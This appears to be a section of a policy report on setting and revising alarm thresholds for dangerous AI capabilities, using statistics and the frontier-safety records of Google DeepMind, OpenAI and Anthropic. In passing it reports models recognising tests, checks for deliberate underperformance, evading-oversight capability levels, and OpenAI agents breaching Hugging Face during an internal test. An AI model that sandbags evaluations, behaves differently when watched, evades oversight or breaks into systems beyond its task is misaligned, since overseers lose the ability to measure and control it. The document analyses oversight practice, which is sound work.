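A reading means little without the test version and the computing budget. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model did considerably worse on hacking tests in Deep Think mode, which reasons at greater length, once Google accounted for computing costs. The distance to the limit should be based on the limit in force on the day of the reading, because the limit moves when the number of models changes. The entry for the response should include its cost and duration, so that the regulator can check its assumptions of $1 million and two months.

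The later finding is the hardest part to fill in. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. A record that counted only attacks would make the most useful alarms look false. A fairer test is what the model could do without its safeguards. In the invented example, an alarm is true if the model would have reached 70 before safeguards were ready. If the developer abandons the model after the alarm, nobody may find out whether it would have, and the entry should then be marked "unknown" instead of "false".

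The record also has to include tests that did not trigger the alarm. Suppose every model in a group has a true level of 60, and testers underestimate it by 3 points on average. The average score is then 57, but among the models that score above the alarm threshold of 55.4 it is about 59, because tests that miss fewer points are more likely to trigger the alarm. Someone who looked only at alarms would conclude that testers underestimate the level by about 1 point instead of 3.

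With enough entries, some patterns point to a particular fault:

| Pattern in the record | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Many false alarms, all from models that later tests also place far below the limit | The alarm is too low |
| Models pass without an alarm and later prove to be over the limit, or reach it before safeguards are ready | The alarm is too high |
| Harmless and dangerous models get similar scores, most models get nearly full marks, or harm comes from a skill the test leaves out | The test measures the wrong thing |

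Moving the threshold cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Raising it can hide the fault for a while, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms whether or not the test works.

### Twenty false alarms in a row

If a share p of alarms are true and the alarms are independent, the chance that n in a row are all false is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5 percent:

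highest plausible share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| False alarms in a row | Highest plausible share of true alarms |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | just under 5 percent |

In the invented example, responding is worthwhile if more than 5 percent of alarms are true. After twenty false alarms in a row, the share of true alarms could still be 14 percent, so the regulator can't conclude that responding is a waste. If the share were exactly 5 percent, twenty false alarms in a row would happen about 36 percent of the time. The regulator would need to see about 59 false alarms in a row to rule that share out.

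Collecting 59 false alarms would take more than 16 years if the regulator had ten models with an average score of 50 and tested each every three months, because they would produce only about three and a half false alarms a year. The alarms are also unlikely to be independent. If the twenty alarms came from five families of closely related models, they might provide little more evidence than five independent alarms, and the bound would be nearer 45 percent.

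The regulator has even less evidence for deciding whether to raise the alarm threshold from 55 to 58, because the change affects only models that score between those values. If 12 of the 20 alarms fell in that range, the bound for them is 22 percent.

Twenty false alarms do count against some stronger assumptions. In the earlier case of 100 models, about 32 percent of alarms were true. At that rate, the chance of twenty false alarms in a row is less than 1 in 2,000. Either dangerous models are rarer than in that case or the test is worse at distinguishing them from safe ones, and the regulator should find out which before changing the threshold.

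A critic could object that the bound is the wrong test, because the cost-loss rule uses the best estimate of a probability, not the highest plausible one. Laplace's rule of succession, a common estimate for short records, adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the record. After twenty false alarms, it gives 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent, just below the 5 percent needed to justify a response.

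This is a fair objection, but the estimate would jump to almost 9 percent if the next alarm were true. Raising the alarm to 58 would also mean losing evidence that could show the change was a mistake, because nobody would investigate a model that scores 56 and find out whether it was dangerous. Waiting at 55 means some unnecessary investigations, but their results add to the record.

The other columns of the record can justify a change much sooner. If the twenty responses cost an average of $4 million instead of $1 million, the cost-loss ratio is 20 percent. The bound of 14 percent is below that ratio, which is enough to show that the average alarm doesn't justify a full response. Fourteen false alarms in a row would have been enough to show this. The regulator could raise the alarm threshold to 59 or look for a cheaper first response.

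Twenty tests can also give a decent estimate of how much testers miss. If each score has a random error of 4 points, the average gap between twenty models' scores and their later best results is accurate to within about 2 points. If that gap turns out to be 6 points instead of the assumed 3, the alarm threshold should fall to about 52, even if every alarm so far has been false.

Changes outside the test can also require moving a threshold. If the number of models grows from ten to twenty, each model's share of the tolerable risk halves and the limit falls from 70 to 64. The expected harm from a missed model at the limit also halves, which raises the cost-loss ratio to 10 percent. The regulator in the example should therefore keep the alarm at 55 while there are ten models and responses cost what it expected, but lower it to about 51 if the number of models doubles.

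### Google's alerts

Google's cyber alert has gone off for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Each time, the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, so all four count as false alarms in the sense used here. Four false alarms are still compatible with a true-alarm share of up to 53 percent. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because 3.1 Pro builds on 3 Pro and their alarms are not independent.

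The alert led Google to add safeguards and test more often, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the old hacking test. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 of the 12, but none of the 13 in the new set. Google found that two of the 11 solutions used shortcuts, but counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges properly. Google was right to count the doubtful results, and because it disclosed the shortcuts, others can recalculate the score as 9.

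Google's alert has stayed on for four models, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart. It is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and by Google's own findings, no model had reached that level at any of the next three assessments. For a dangerous capability, an early alarm is much better than a late one. But after the first crossing, outsiders needed a second marker closer to the critical level. The new challenges could provide one if Google stated how many a model would have to solve.

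Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026, has brought the alarm closer to the limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In its summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or the lower, tracked level for evading human oversight.

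The wording leaves it unclear how serious this alarm is. In 2025 Google had a designation for a model that it "cannot rule out being at" a critical level, and treated such a model as if it had reached that level. Being unable to rule out that a model is approaching the level is a weaker claim, and it could describe almost any model that has set off an alert.

Google seems to have taken the result seriously. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the first outside users were trusted cyber defenders, who would get a version without the cyber restrictions. Paying customers were to follow after Google strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Argon is near the critical level for cyberattacks, Google had more than a year to prepare after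 the first alert, and the staged release suggests that it used some of that time.

Alerts that were not triggered are harder to check. Google DeepMind says that when a model stays below an alert threshold, it assumes no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert thresholds for biology and for evading oversight. Eight months later, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical levels in both areas. This doesn't contradict the assumption, since Google may have run other tests in between and has not said that Argon reached either level. To check the assumption, an outsider would need the date and result of each test in those eight months.

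Readings below an alert can still be informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly perfectly on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its uneven performance on the other tests kept it below the alert. On a set of AI research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. Both were below the alert for automated AI research, but nobody outside Google can tell how far below without knowing the alert's value. Google DeepMind reports that Argon does not significantly accelerate AI research from start to finish, though models now automate parts of the work.

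Two problems make Argon's results harder to compare with earlier ones. thezvi complains that Google compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever makes Argon look better. He also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reflect what it would do in use. Google's report has a section on whether Argon deliberately underperformed in the biology tests, and every future entry in the record should cover this too.

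### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. In July 2025 the company rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the same rating for cyber capabilities. OpenAI applied both ratings as a precaution, without proof that either system had crossed the threshold.

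In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had first given a High rating for cyber five months earlier, so the alarm came before the breach. But a High rating mainly controls what the company releases, and the breach happened during an internal test. The duties that apply during development begin at Critical, and OpenAI first gave that rating for cyber to GPT-6 Astra in September, seven weeks after the breach.

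This sequence shows that a threshold tied to release can miss harm that happens before release. Lowering the score for a High rating would not have fixed this. Isolating the test more strictly might have, and the duty to do so could start at a lower rating. The sequence does not prove that the Critical rating came too late, because agents may be able to break into a company without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical.

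The Critical rating changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not stop the release. Axios reported in September that the company would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the wider rollout began two days after the rating. The breach may have had at least as much effect as the rating. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the breach and planned to rewrite its safety rules.

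Anthropic's clearest alarm came in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. These include stronger defences against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out that it did. It put them in place before release, so the alarm was early and changed what the company did.

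In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind that decision. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. A developer can weaken a threshold this way without changing its value, because the same reading then leads to a milder response. The record therefore has to include both what the developer did and what the rules required at the time.

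| Alarm | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Added protections before release | New policy in February 2026 without the pledge to pause |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Added safeguards as a precaution | No proof at the time that the model had crossed the threshold |
| Google, biology and chemistry alert, August 2025 | Added safeguards before release | Google later judged the critical level not reached |
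| Google, cyber alert, 2025 to 2026 | Added safeguards and tested more often | Critical level not reached by four models; Argon possibly close |
| OpenAI, High in cyber, February 2026 | Added safeguards as a precaution | Breach during the company's own testing in July |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber, September 2026 | Restricted the strongest cyber capabilities | Too recent to judge |

Most of these alarms led to action before anyone had proved a danger, as alarms are meant to. But we can't tell from them how often the developers' thresholds miss dangerous models. If a regulator tested 20 models that had passed without an alarm and found none dangerous, up to 14 percent of such models could still be dangerous. To show that the share is below the 0.6 percent in the earlier invented example, the regulator would need to test about 500 models, far more than the number of frontier models.

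### Better calibration or motivated reasoning

In August 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the company's biology alert, and said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. The company published a new version of its framework on 22 September. In November, it reported that further analysis had found that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, and that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and in some ways more capable model, had not reached the alert under the new framework.

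The definition of the critical level had changed in between. The old one applied to a model that could significantly help an attacker with few resources, and so substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one applies to a model whose help to attackers with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". It covers more kinds of attacker, but applying it requires estimating the expected harm as well as what an attacker becomes able to do.

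There is a good case that this was better calibration. Technical knowledge does not give an attacker materials, equipment or laboratory skill, as Google had already pointed out in August. Two months before the Gemini 3 Pro results, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. Google also kept its biology safeguards in place after the alert was off, so the new definition did not immediately save it any work.

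There are several reasons to suspect motivated reasoning. The new definition came seven weeks after a model had set off the alert. Under that definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not set it off, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and about as well on questions about virology procedures. The new definition is also harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on estimates of expected harm that Google calls "highly uncertain". And within a year of the November report, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the new critical level.

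The evidence does not settle which reading is right. Google's continued safeguards favour calibration, because a company looking for an excuse to drop them would probably have done so. The main reason for doubt is that Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's result only under the new definition. If it had scored both models under both definitions, readers could have seen whether the new definition also cleared Deep Think, or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old alert.

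Some signs can help to separate the two in other cases:

| What to look at | Suggests better calibration | Suggests motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer gave its reasons before a model reached the threshold | The reasons appeared once a model had reached it |
| Evidence | A new trial or measurement contradicts the old risk model | The evidence is the same but the wording is new |
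| Earlier models | The developer scores them under both versions | Only the newest model gets a score |
| Safeguards | They stay until separate evidence shows they are unnecessary | They disappear along with the alarm |
| Direction | Some revisions tighten the rules | Every revision loosens them |

A run of revisions that loosen a threshold doesn't prove bad faith. People who know little about a danger tend to set the first threshold cautiously, so honest learning may loosen it more often than not. Five loosening revisions in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time if both directions were equally likely, but they may not be. Google's revisions have gone both ways. In April 2026 it added tracked levels and raised the standard of security it recommends for models that reach its critical levels for misuse.

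Google's rule for moving an alert threshold after an alert allows either reading. Google itself judges whether the risks remain acceptable and whether the model is still far from the critical level, and it can make that judgement while a finished model is waiting for release. The rule doesn't require stronger evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening one. When an alert threshold rests on expert judgement instead of a score, outsiders may have no number that would show them it has moved.

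A developer's tolerance for risk can also change while its thresholds stay the same. Google may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so its standard can loosen along with theirs without any revision appearing in its version history.

### Rules for moving a threshold

A regulator or developer can make motivated changes harder by deciding in advance what would justify a change. In the invented example, the regulator could announce that it will recalculate the alarm if the first ten responses cost more than $2 million on average. An average of $2 million would double the ratio to 10 percent and move the alarm to 57. Developers would know what evidence to collect, and nobody could invent a reason for the change after seeing a particular model's score.

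Changes to a threshold should also apply only to later models. A developer whose model has set off an alarm would complete the response under the old threshold, even while arguing for a new one. This removes most of the immediate incentive to change it.

Somebody outside the developer should review the evidence for moving a threshold and be able to refuse the change. US nuclear staff needed their commission's approval to abandon a guideline that had failed its check, but AI developers mostly approve their own changes. Google's corporate governance bodies review its framework, and the company may involve outside experts "as needed". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not specifying when experts would be involved or what information they would receive. The framework also doesn't specify who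 can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The review notes that Anthropic has committed to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

Outside review matters most where a decision depends on overall judgement. thezvi observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He finds the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far, but thinks the approach fails completely if the people in charge only want to appear safe. An outside reviewer who sees the same evidence can at least record a disagreement.

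Raising an alarm threshold should require stronger evidence than lowering it, because missed dangers are worse than false alarms in the invented example, and a mistaken increase is harder to detect than a mistaken decrease. The regulator could lower the threshold whenever its best estimate indicates that the threshold is too high, but raise it only if the 95 percent bound also supports the change. After twenty false alarms, the best estimate is 4.5 percent and the bound is 14 percent, so the threshold in the example stays at 55.

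The drawback is that a threshold that is easy to lower and hard to raise will tend to drift downwards. Every scare lowers it a little, and nobody ever gathers the 59 false alarms needed to raise it again. Developers would then spend more and more on investigating harmless models and might reasonably stop taking the investigations seriously.

A partial increase avoids much of this problem. For models between 55 and 58, the regulator could stop requiring full safeguards but keep the $200,000 thorough test. Developers would save most of the cost, and the record would keep growing for the models the change affects. If the thorough test finds a dangerous model in that range, the regulator can reverse the change before missing many others.

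Reviews should also happen on fixed dates, so that nobody can time a change to suit a release. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Frequent revision is understandable in a new field, but each new definition restarts the record, and none of these versions was in force long enough to collect more than a few alarms. Running the old threshold alongside the new one for a year would link the two records. An urgent danger could still justify lowering a threshold between reviews, but a request to raise one can almost always wait.

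### Powers to amend the law

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new act of Parliament. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. By late July 2026 the Commission had not used this power to change the figure.

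A threshold can reflect the state of the art without tracking risk. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper and brings more ordinary models above the threshold, which officials with a growing workload may treat as a reason to raise it. The Act uses the same procedure in both cases, with no stricter test for raising the threshold.

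Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which contain the threshold. The fixed date makes an outdated threshold harder to ignore, but a bill to change it may take a long time to pass or may fail.

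A faster procedure also allows a less burdensome threshold. In the invented calculation for a legal trigger, lawmakers needed two years to respond, so the trigger had to be set at 5.6 × 10^24 operations to allow for better algorithms in the meantime. If they could amend it within six months, it could start at about 2.9 × 10^25, roughly five times as high, and still catch the same models. This works only if someone amends the trigger every time algorithms improve. A regulator that can amend it quickly but rarely does should set it as low as if it had to wait for the legislature.
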